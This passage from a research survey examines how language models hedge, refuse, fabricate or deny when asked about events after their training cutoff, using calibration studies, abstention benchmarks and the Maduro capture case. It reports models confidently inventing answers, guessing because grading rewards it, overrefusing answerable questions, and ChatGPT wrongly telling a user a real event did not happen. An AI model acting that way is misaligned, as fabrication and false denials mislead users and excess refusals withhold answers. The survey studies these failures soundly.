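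Neither study reports semantic entropy, and there seems to be no published test comparing it on real post-cutoff questions and equally difficult older ones. The average of 0.790 doesn't provide that comparison, because Farquhar and colleagues did not separate their questions by date. There is also little evidence on stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, explicitly excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

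### Made-up and obscure subjects

Researchers have tested models more often on things that don't exist than on new things. A made-up syndrome resembles a new product in that the model has no information about either.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families about common facts and about facts that sound implausible, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. They also asked about plausible inventions, obvious inventions, and things the models could not know, such as when it would rain the following Thursday. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across all the models. It is unclear why, because the paper also states that models often fabricate with low entropy and that the signal reversed for made-up citations.

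Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36, well below chance. The models reported their highest confidence on the plausible inventions. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, but an operator could not rely on this. The models did report more uncertainty about unknowable things such as the weather, so the direction of the signal depends on the mix of questions.

It is hard to say which of these groups a new product would resemble. Its name sounds plausible, like that of the made-up syndrome, but a question about it may contain a recent date that makes the model answer cautiously. Confidently denying that something exists is correct for the made-up syndrome but wrong for a new product, so a detector that does well on made-up things may miss confident denials of real ones.

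*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear separation between questions that a model can answer and questions that it can't. On the paper's scale, answerable questions have an entropy of 40 or less and unanswerable ones 170 or more, with about 20% in between. But the tests used existing sets of unanswerable questions and others that the method generated. Many questions about new products have simple answers that are missing from the model's weights, so these thresholds may not apply to them.

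Uncertainty scores perform much worse on individual names and facts within a longer text. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested whether they could pick out the false ones in biographies. With models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, token likelihood and entropy reached AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.59. Focus, a more elaborate score, reached 0.77 to 0.78 with the same models. An operator whose users mostly request long answers should therefore not expect token entropy to work as well as it does on short questions.

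### Stated confidence after wrong answers

A stated confidence of 80% is well calibrated if about 80% of such answers are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number, acc(b) is the share that are correct and conf(b) is the average stated confidence. If a model states 90% for 100 answers and gets 60 right, the ECE is 0.30. AUROC does not measure this gap. A model that always states 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong has a perfect AUROC, even though its figures are far too high for the wrong answers.

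Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English trivia questions and on 201 questions about local events. Native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote the 201 questions from regional news, and all the events took place before the models' cutoffs.

| Model and questions | ECE before answering | ECE after answering | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
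| GPT-5.4, English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, local Marathi facts | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local Marathi facts | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Before answering, both models were close to chance at predicting which local questions they would get right. Translating the trivia questions into Marathi changed calibration much less, so language alone doesn't explain this. The more likely cause is that the training data contain little about these events, as they would about something that first appeared shortly before the cutoff. But the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways too, as Kale acknowledges, and they don't cover anything after the cutoff.

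Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. Answers with hallucinated knowledge had the highest stated confidence, averaging 0.837 before the model answered and 0.758 afterwards. The definitions of the error types may explain part of this difference. Annotators chose "hallucinated knowledge" when a model confidently made something up and "knowledge gap" when it lacked information or openly hedged, so they may have put some less confident fabrications in the second category.

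Other studies also show that asking for confidence after the answer helps, though not very much. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on 1,800 samples per subject area. Confidence was generally more accurate after the answer, with the largest gains in mathematics and smaller ones in factual recall. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), token entropy from a single answer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence, which can be near chance.

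*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. On a question set with four difficulty levels, overconfidence increased with difficulty because the models didn't lower their stated confidence enough on the harder questions. If the same applies to questions about new things, where a model can often only guess, its stated confidence will be far too high.

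Asking a model to rate competing answers as well can expose an inflated figure. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had Qwen3-8B rate ten claims for each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ratings for a question should add up to about 1 if they reflect that only one answer can be right, or to about 0 if they reflect that the model has no relevant knowledge. Instead, the total tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. A rating of 80% for one club as the coach's previous employer means little if the model gives four other clubs 70% each.

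Training can improve stated confidence considerably. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model according to both its answer and its stated confidence p. A correct answer earned 2p − p², and a wrong one −p². If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²,

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right.

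| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.523 | 0.045 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 | 92.4% | 34.9% |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from lower confidence in wrong answers. The last two rows follow the paper's definitions, but the paper also describes using a language model to sort errors by their reasoning text, without considering the stated confidence. This leaves some doubt about how those percentages were calculated.

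Applying this method to a deployed model would mean changing its weights and releasing a new version. In tests on standard factual datasets, the method reduced overconfident errors most on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, some wrong answers still had moderate confidence. An operator would still need to test the new version on questions from after its cutoff, because a model can learn to be cautious about difficult questions without becoming cautious about new names.

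## Hedging and refusal after the cutoff

An operator who can't see a model's token probabilities can still count the qualifying words, cutoff disclaimers and refusals in its text. Qualifying words, such as "probably" or "I think", make an answer less definite. A cutoff disclaimer, such as "as of my last update", warns that an answer may be outdated. Both are forms of hedging, because the model still answers, whereas in a refusal it gives no answer.

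The distinction between hedging and refusal matters most for superseded facts. Suppose a model replies, "As of my last update, the club's coach was…", and gives the old name. The name is outdated, but the user has a warning. An operator who counts only refusals will miss this reply, and one who counts every sign of doubt will treat it the same as "I don't know". Counting hedged answers and refusals separately is therefore useful.

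Operators need to count safety refusals separately from refusals caused by uncertainty. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests the two kinds on different sets of questions because safety refusals come from a policy. Live traffic contains both, so operators have to sort refusals by the reason the model gives.

### Phrase lists and judging models

The easiest way to count hedges and refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I don't know" and "knowledge cutoff". This wrongly flags a reply that translates "I don't know" into French, and it misses "I have no record of that match". Many researchers therefore give each question and reply to a second language model, the judge, and ask it to classify the reply.

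*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It combines 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they cannot reliably answer a question. The benchmark counts refusals, requests for clarification and corrections of a false assumption as abstention. For questions whose answers change over time, it also counts an approximate answer with a cutoff disclaimer, so the reply about the old coach would qualify.

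To check the judge, they labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by hand. They used half to improve the judge's instructions and the other half for the final test. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that were abstentions, and recall is the share of abstentions that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
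| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

They chose the smallest model because it was cheap and had the highest recall. With about 150 test replies, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so the table doesn't show that any of the three models is more accurate overall. The judge's instructions also included the reference answer and a label for whether abstention was appropriate, with a warning that these could be wrong. An operator has neither the answer nor the label for live questions, so the judge may do worse on them.

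Errors by the judge also make changes look smaller. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of ordinary answers. If the true abstention rate is r, the judge will report

0.83 · r + 0.09 · (1 − r).

When the true rate r triples from 5% to 15%, the reported rate grows by little more than half, from 12.7% to 20.1%. Replacing the judge also changes both constants, and an operator could mistake the resulting shift in the reported rate for a change in the model.

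Later studies vary the method. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the AbstentionBench instructions but uses a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and averages over three sampled replies to each question. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first apply simple matching rules and send a reply to a judge only if the rules can't classify it. Applying matching rules first would suit a service with heavy traffic, since most plain refusals use a few standard phrases that rules can match.

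### Refusals on dated news questions

*LLMLagBench* measures how refusals change around the end of a model's knowledge. To build it, researchers at the University of Lodz collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. The stories they selected had appeared in ten outlets on average. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 8,400 candidate questions from the articles. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week.

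Questions such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 were suitable because nobody could have answered them before the news came out. Questions with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, were rejected.

Every model received the same instructions, which asked for a concise answer with no comments or speculation and added, "If you don't know the answer, simply write 'I don't know'." DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 with one and 0.83 with the other. DeepSeek-V3 identified refusals and evasive replies in a separate pass, which these kappa values don't cover.

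To find where a model's knowledge ends, the researchers put its scores in order of event date and looked for changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. They used an algorithm called Pruned Exact Linear Time (PELT). It divides a series into segments and minimises

Σⱼ C(segment j) + β · m,

where m is the number of changepoints, C measures how much the scores vary within a segment, and β is a penalty for each changepoint. A common choice for C is the sum of squared differences from the segment's mean. Without the penalty, the best solution would put a changepoint wherever the score changed.

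Suppose the scores for eight questions are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. As a single segment, they have a mean of 1 and a total squared error of 6. Splitting them in the middle gives means of 1.75 and 0.25 and a squared error of 0.75 for each half, or 1.5 in total. With a penalty of β = 1 per changepoint, the split is worthwhile because 1.5 + 1 is less than 6. A second split would reduce the error by at most 0.25, which is less than the added penalty, so PELT returns one changepoint.

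PELT does not try every possible division. It goes through the series once and calculates the lowest cost F(t) for the first t scores as

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s+1 … t) + β],

where s is the position of the last changepoint. If F(s) + C(s+1 … t) is already at least F(t), then s can't be the best last changepoint for any longer series either, and the algorithm discards it. This pruning makes PELT fast while still guaranteeing the best solution.

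Grok-4 averaged a score of 1.67 until November 2024. PELT found changepoints in that month and at the start of January 2025, and Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% before the first to 77.0% after the second. GPT-OSS-120B had one changepoint, in September 2023, and its refusal rate rose from 5.9% to 32.2%. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 12.6% in January 2024.

Claude Sonnet 4 had changepoints in February 2023 and December 2024. It refused 28.7% of questions about events before the first changepoint, 46.8% between the two and 95.1% after the second. The researchers suggest that the model's initial training ended in early 2023 and that later training covered newer events only selectively.

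The refusals can account for the first of these drops, when the average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023. If every refusal scored 0, the average for questions the model answered was 1.25/0.713 = 1.75 before the changepoint and 0.93/0.532 = 1.75 after it. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore answered a smaller share of questions about 2023 and 2024 but apparently did as well on those it answered. It is unclear from the scores whether the model knew less about these years or had become more cautious about them.

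### What a refusal says about the date of a question

An operator could treat each refusal as a sign that the question concerns an event after the model's last changepoint. Sensitivity is then the refusal rate on newer events, and specificity is the share of questions about older events that the model does not refuse. The ratio in the table is the refusal rate on newer events divided by the rate on older ones. The last column assumes that 5% of factual questions are about newer events.

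| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ratio of refusal rates | AUROC | Share of refusals that concern newer events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.6% | 99.6% | 32 | 0.56 | 62% |
| Grok-4 | 77.0% | 93.5% | 12 | 0.85 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2% | 94.1% | 5.5 | 0.63 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 53.2% | 2.0 | 0.74 | 10% |

(For Grok-4, the table leaves out the six weeks between its two changepoints. For Claude Sonnet 4, older events are those between its two changepoints.)

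If 50 of 1,000 factual questions were about newer events, Claude Sonnet 4 would refuse 48 of those 50 but also about 445 of the other 950. A single refusal would therefore be weak evidence that the question was about a newer event. Gemma 3 4B would refuse about six of the newer questions and four of the older ones, so its refusals would be much better evidence. However, it would try to answer the other 44 newer questions, probably with invented or outdated information.

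The ratio of 32 is also very uncertain. At seven questions a week, Gemma 3 4B received about 1,100 questions on events before its changepoint. It refused 0.4% of them, or only four or five. A few more refusals would have halved the ratio.

Refusal rates after the last changepoint ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that smaller models refuse less and are therefore more likely to invent answers about recent events. The Gemma models fit this pattern, since the 27B version refused 46.1%. But Ministral 8B refused 92% and Llama 3.1 8B refused 81%, so size alone doesn't determine the rate. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 87% of all questions and had no changepoint, so its refusals gave almost no information about dates.

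The LLMLagBench prompt includes instructions to write "I don't know" and not to speculate. Ordinary users don't usually give these instructions, so refusal rates are probably lower in live traffic. The prompt's instruction to add no comments also discourages cutoff disclaimers, which a live model might give alongside the same answers.

Li, Zhou and colleagues ran AbstentionBench with and without an instruction to abstain when appropriate. The instruction raised the recall of Qwen3-14B's base version from 38.7% to 59.5%. After the same model was trained on mathematics, the instruction raised its recall only from 45.2% to 49.9%. Because the effect of the wording differs even between two versions of the same model, an operator can't convert benchmark rates into live rates with one fixed correction.

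### Questions whose answers have changed

LLMLagBench tests models on new events. AbstentionBench also covers superseded facts, in a category called "stale". The main source is FreshQA, a set of questions whose maintainers keep the answers up to date. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the versions from 28 October and 18 December 2024, and labelled a question as one on which a model should abstain if its answer had changed between them.

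A model has no information about which answers changed in those seven weeks, so to score well it has to hedge on the kinds of questions whose answers often change. For example, when the researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B for the current audience score of a television series, it replied that its last update was in September 2023 and suggested checking the website, which counted as a correct abstention.

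The labels are less fair to models with older training data. If an answer changed in March 2024, both versions of FreshQA contain the new answer, so the question counts as answerable. A model whose training data end in December 2023 would be right to hedge, but the benchmark would count this as excessive caution.

Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.95 on the full stale category and 0.74 on a smaller version of the benchmark with at most 100 questions per dataset. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, an independent implementation that uses the smaller version, found a recall of 0.76 on FreshQA for the same model. The gap between the full and smaller versions was much larger for the stale category than for most others, so results on small sets of changed facts should be treated with caution.

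The 2025 tests also found that models with more correct answers on FreshQA tended to abstain less on the changed questions, although the relationship was reversed on mathematics problems with missing information. If the FreshQA pattern holds more generally, replacing a model with a more accurate one could reduce the hedging that an operator relies on to detect outdated facts.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and the same small judge. They report the judge's accuracy as 82.3% instead of 88%. Their published percentages fit a set of 56 changed and 44 unchanged questions, which gives the following counts.

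| Model | Abstained on changed questions | Abstained on unchanged questions | Accuracy on unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 of 56 (73.2%) | 12 of 44 (27%) | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 of 56 (35.7%) | 6 of 44 (14%) | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 11 of 56 (19.6%) | 0 of 44 | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 40 of 56 (71.4%) | 21 of 44 (48%) | 52.3% |

The most accurate model again abstained least. This may be partly due to the scoring, since a model that abstains on an unchanged question can't get it right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 12 of the 44 unchanged questions and Gemini 3 on none, which could explain much of the difference in their accuracy.

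Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained about twice as often as GPT-5.2 on both changed and unchanged questions. Each model was around 2.6 times as likely to abstain on a changed question as on an unchanged one. The two seem to differ more in general caution than in their ability to tell which facts are likely to change.

Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low recall to overconfidence on time-sensitive questions, but it may have another cause. The three commercial models came out in late 2025. If the researchers used AbstentionBench's default versions of FreshQA, which date from 2024, the models may have learned the new answers in training. Answering would then have been correct, and the low recall would not show how the models treat facts that changed after their training. For this reason, AbstentionBench's instructions are to choose one FreshQA version from before a model's cutoff and one from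 after it.

### How post-training sets the level of refusal

After learning from raw text, a model goes through further stages called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns to produce replies closer to those that people or other models preferred. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards, such as for correct answers to mathematics problems.

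The reward scheme determines when refusing is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while a refusal earns nothing, so the model should always guess. Pan and colleagues start from a scheme in which a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal still earns 0. The average reward for answering is then

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

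which is positive only if p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer cost 3, the threshold would be 0.75. Two developers could therefore start with the same knowledge in the weights and end up with very different refusal rates.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of each post-training stage with Tülu 3, a series of models whose developer released a version after every stage. The table gives average recall over all of AbstentionBench.

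| Version | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Preference training raised recall, and reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. On stale questions, post-training of the 8B model also reduced precision, so a larger share of its hedges were on facts that had not changed. These results may not be typical, because Tülu's training data included examples from the same source as one of the benchmark's datasets.

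Training models to reason at length had a larger effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Average recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 for the Llama-based version of DeepSeek R1 and from 0.71 to 0.43 for s1.1. The paper reports an average drop of 24%, but this figure is in percentage points. The relative drops were about 30% and 39%.

The drop is an average over all the datasets, most of which are unrelated to dates. LLMLagBench includes a comparison more relevant to the knowledge cutoff. DeepSeek built V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same base model, and the last changepoint for both tested versions was in July 2024. For questions after that point, V3 refused 93% and R1 refused 61%. Other differences in post-training may have contributed to this gap, but it is in the same direction as the drop.

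More recent studies also find that models abstain less with reasoning, though they did not test outdated facts. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six pairs of models and finds a wider gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), higher reasoning settings made GPT-5.4 less likely to abstain on robot instructions that it could not properly carry out.

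A model's reasoning often contains hedges that its final answer omits. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, even where the model answered definitively. An operator who can see the reasoning could count hedges there. But including the reasoning lowered precision, especially for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to interrupt itself with "Wait" and reconsider.

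### Training a model to abstain on questions about time

If post-training can reduce abstention, developers might also use it to teach models to abstain. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Silence Is Golden*, using TimeQA, a dataset of questions about facts that hold only for certain periods. Each question comes with a document, and some questions have no answer. For example, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre when asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, when she was between marriages. The model could base its answer on the document, so the test measures reasoning about dates more than knowledge stored in the weights.

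Supervised fine-tuning made the models overconfident. They replied "No Answer" to fewer answerable questions, but also to fewer unanswerable ones. Reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easier half of TimeQA but worsened it on the harder half.

The model rarely abstained when trained on the original easy set, in which 12.4% of questions had no answer. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, it abstained every time.

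The rewards may explain both results. A correct "No Answer" scored 1 point, and an exactly correct answer scored 2. Let u be the share of questions without an answer, and c the chance of answering the others exactly right. Ignoring partial credit, a model that can't tell the two kinds of questions apart scores u on average if it always abstains and 2(1 − u)c if it always answers. With u = 0.124, answering scores higher whenever c is above 7%. With u = 0.5, abstaining scores higher whenever c is below 50%. After training on the original mix, the model gave exactly correct answers 43.4% of the time, which is between these two thresholds.

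The training also transferred poorly. Beforehand, Qwen2.5-1.5B abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easy half of TimeQA, it abstained on 11 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones. Training a model to be careful with dates in one setting could therefore almost eliminate its refusals in another, and an operator who counts refusals would see a sudden fall that no change in the world had caused.

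Zhou and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when the prompt included more extracted facts. An operator who adds a search tool might see refusals fall for the same reason, whether or not the search results contain the current answer.

### Declared cutoffs

A system prompt can change how much a model hedges without any training. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question false assumptions. It also gave their knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and told them to answer as a well-informed person would have at that time. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant fall in precision.

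The researchers used the same date for every model, although OpenAI gives October 2023 as GPT-4o's cutoff. Because they introduced the date and the other instructions together, the experiment doesn't show how much the date contributed. Paleka and colleagues' example of the Biden–Xi meeting suggests, though, that a date alone may matter.

A model's refusals don't always match the cutoff it reports. In the LLMLagBench tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff but refused only 5.9% of questions about events up to September 2023. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, but its refusals rose sharply only for events about a year later, near the end of its measured knowledge.

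A sharp rise in refusals at the measured knowledge cutoff can be hard to interpret, because refusals also lower the score that PELT uses to find the cutoff. If a developer had trained a model to decline questions about events after June, its score would fall after June even if its weights contained facts from August. LLMLagBench reports refusal rates alongside the scores for this reason. Multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option can show whether a model lacks the knowledge or is declining to answer, as they did for GPT-6 Astra in FinCutBench.

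An operator could also ask the same multiple-choice and open questions under system prompts that state different cutoff dates. If the refusal rate on the open questions changes with the date while multiple-choice accuracy stays the same, the refusals depend at least partly on the stated date. Editing that date in the live system prompt would then shift the normal refusal rate, just as switching models can.

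## Invented answers and denials of real events

A model that has no information about a new event may invent an answer instead of refusing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this happens partly because of how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

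### The expected score of a guess

The incentive is the same as with a training reward that gives no credit for refusals. If the model's best guess at the new coach's previous club has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

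Counting only correct answers can change how models rank. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 400 and scores 600. The second guesses, gets 30% of the 400 right and scores 720, although 280 of its answers are false.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

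p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t.

| Confidence target t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score of the 30% guess | Score of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

One study examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may occasionally accept wrong answers and so reward guessing even more.

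The argument shows that guessing scores higher than abstaining, but not how many invented answers result. Developers can train models to abstain despite the benchmarks, as the high refusal rates in *LLMLagBench* show, but this training may not carry over to every kind of question. DeepSeek-V3 refused nearly all of that benchmark's questions about the latest events. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

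Some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from raw text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the share of observations made only once so far to estimate the chance that the next one will be new.

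This result doesn't give an error rate for new events, because it assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Questions about events after the cutoff come from a different distribution. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch as a separate source of error.

### Inventing, accepting and denying

Suppose a user asks, "Why did the club's new coach resign last night?" The model is closed-book, meaning it answers from its weights, without search results or documents. The table shows how its reply would fare in two cases, one where the coach did resign and one where the user had only heard a false rumour.

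| Response | Example | If she resigned | If the rumour is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing details | "She resigned after a dispute about transfers." | The reason is probably wrong | Wrong |
| Accepting the user's account | "Her resignation leaves the club without a coach." | Right | Wrong |
| Denying the event | "She has not resigned." | Wrong | Right |
| Refusing | "I have no information about this." | No false claim | No false claim |

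The prompt is identical in both situations, so the model gives each response with the same probability in both. Let a be the probability that it treats the resignation as real, d the probability that it denies it, and r the probability that it refuses, with a + d + r = 1. The model is wrong about whether she resigned with probability d if the event is real and a if it isn't. These two error rates add up to

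d + a = 1 − r.

Only more refusals can reduce the total. If the model denies fewer real events without refusing more often, it will accept more false ones.

The model can still estimate how plausible an event is from how common such events are. For example, a coach resigning is more plausible than an army capturing a president. This helps with ordinary events but causes errors on surprising ones, which users are especially likely to ask about. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked models whether news passages from after their cutoff were fabricated. The models flagged the invented passages, but also nearly half of the genuine ones.

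### Tests with things that do not exist

Researchers can't be sure that a real event is absent from a model's training data, so many invent their own subjects. For *ALCUNA*, an early example, Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) created 3,554 artificial organisms and 84,351 questions about them. Each organism inherited some properties from a real species, while others were altered, dropped or borrowed from related species. The name "Alcuna" combines "alpaca" and "vicuna".

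The prompts described each organism before asking about it, so the test measured whether models could use new information, not whether they would indicate that they lacked it. ChatGPT was good at understanding the new facts and distinguishing them from its existing knowledge of the original species. But almost all the models failed when they had to combine the new facts with older knowledge.

Later tests leave out the description. One part of *HalluLens* (2025) contains questions about made-up animals, plants and bacteria, and another contains questions about businesses, events and product brands whose names a language model generated. Its false acceptance rate is the share of cases in which a model gives information about something that does not exist.

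*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on 62,411 made-up names and terms. Software created names such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" by combining common patterns with rarer words from real names, then discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Some prompts asked whether the thing existed, while others assumed it did and asked, for example, when or where it took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained, and every other reply counted as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates for made-up events, works and places.

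| Model | "Does it exist?" | Questions about its date | Questions about its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

GPT-OSS 20B rarely claimed that a made-up thing existed when asked directly, but it usually gave a location for the thing when the question assumed it was real. An operator who tests only with direct questions could therefore greatly underestimate how often a model invents details. Reasoning models generally did worse than non-reasoning models on questions that assumed existence, although GPT-OSS 20B did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. These results cover only replies that reached a final answer,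 and some replies at the medium setting hit the length limit first.

Larger models were not consistently safer. The 70B Llama model invented places far more often than the 8B version, and the largest Qwen 3 model did worse than the next largest. LLMLagBench, by contrast, concludes that smaller models are more likely to invent answers about recent events. Its prompts told models to write "I don't know" if they lacked the answer, so the two tests may measure different behaviors.

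Jung and Gonen also compared the made-up names with real ones that appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates on made-up names had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare real names, but only 0.322 with those on common names. This is consistent with models being unable to reliably tell rare things from nonexistent ones. However, correlated rates can still differ, and some of the correlation may reflect that some models abstain more than others on everything unfamiliar.

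A reply that counts as abstaining can still contain invented information. The researchers read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of the 64 contained a false claim or mentioned something that did not exist. An operator who treats every abstention as harmless would miss these errors.

A more basic limitation for studying outdated knowledge is that these benchmarks can classify real but recent things as invented. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so a name missing from it may belong to something that appeared later, as Jung and Gonen acknowledge. A correct description of that thing would count as a hallucination. The benchmark also rewards the reply "That does not exist", so training a model to do well on it could make the model deny real events more often.

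*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) covers part of this problem with a programming benchmark. Some of its tasks require packages, protocols or software versions that do not exist. Another 91 tasks are controls, in which a small change makes the request possible, such as replacing a made-up package with a real one that does the same job. A model that rejects unfamiliar requests should do well on the impossible tasks but badly on the controls. To measure how often a model denies that new things exist, such a benchmark would also need controls with packages released after the model's cutoff.

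### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. That morning, a journalist asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI search service Perplexity, why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro (WIRED, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolas Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*).

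Gemini confirmed the US attack on Venezuela and cited 15 sources. Claude initially balked, but Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* does not count it among the systems that got the news wrong. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes passages in which ChatGPT also said that Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the question's premise and said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025".

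The model behind this version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, but ChatGPT could search the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, repeated the test on 5 January, ChatGPT searched for news and answered correctly. The developer is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the article concludes that the system had probably failed to start a search the first time. Perplexity's spokesperson explained its error differently, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it.

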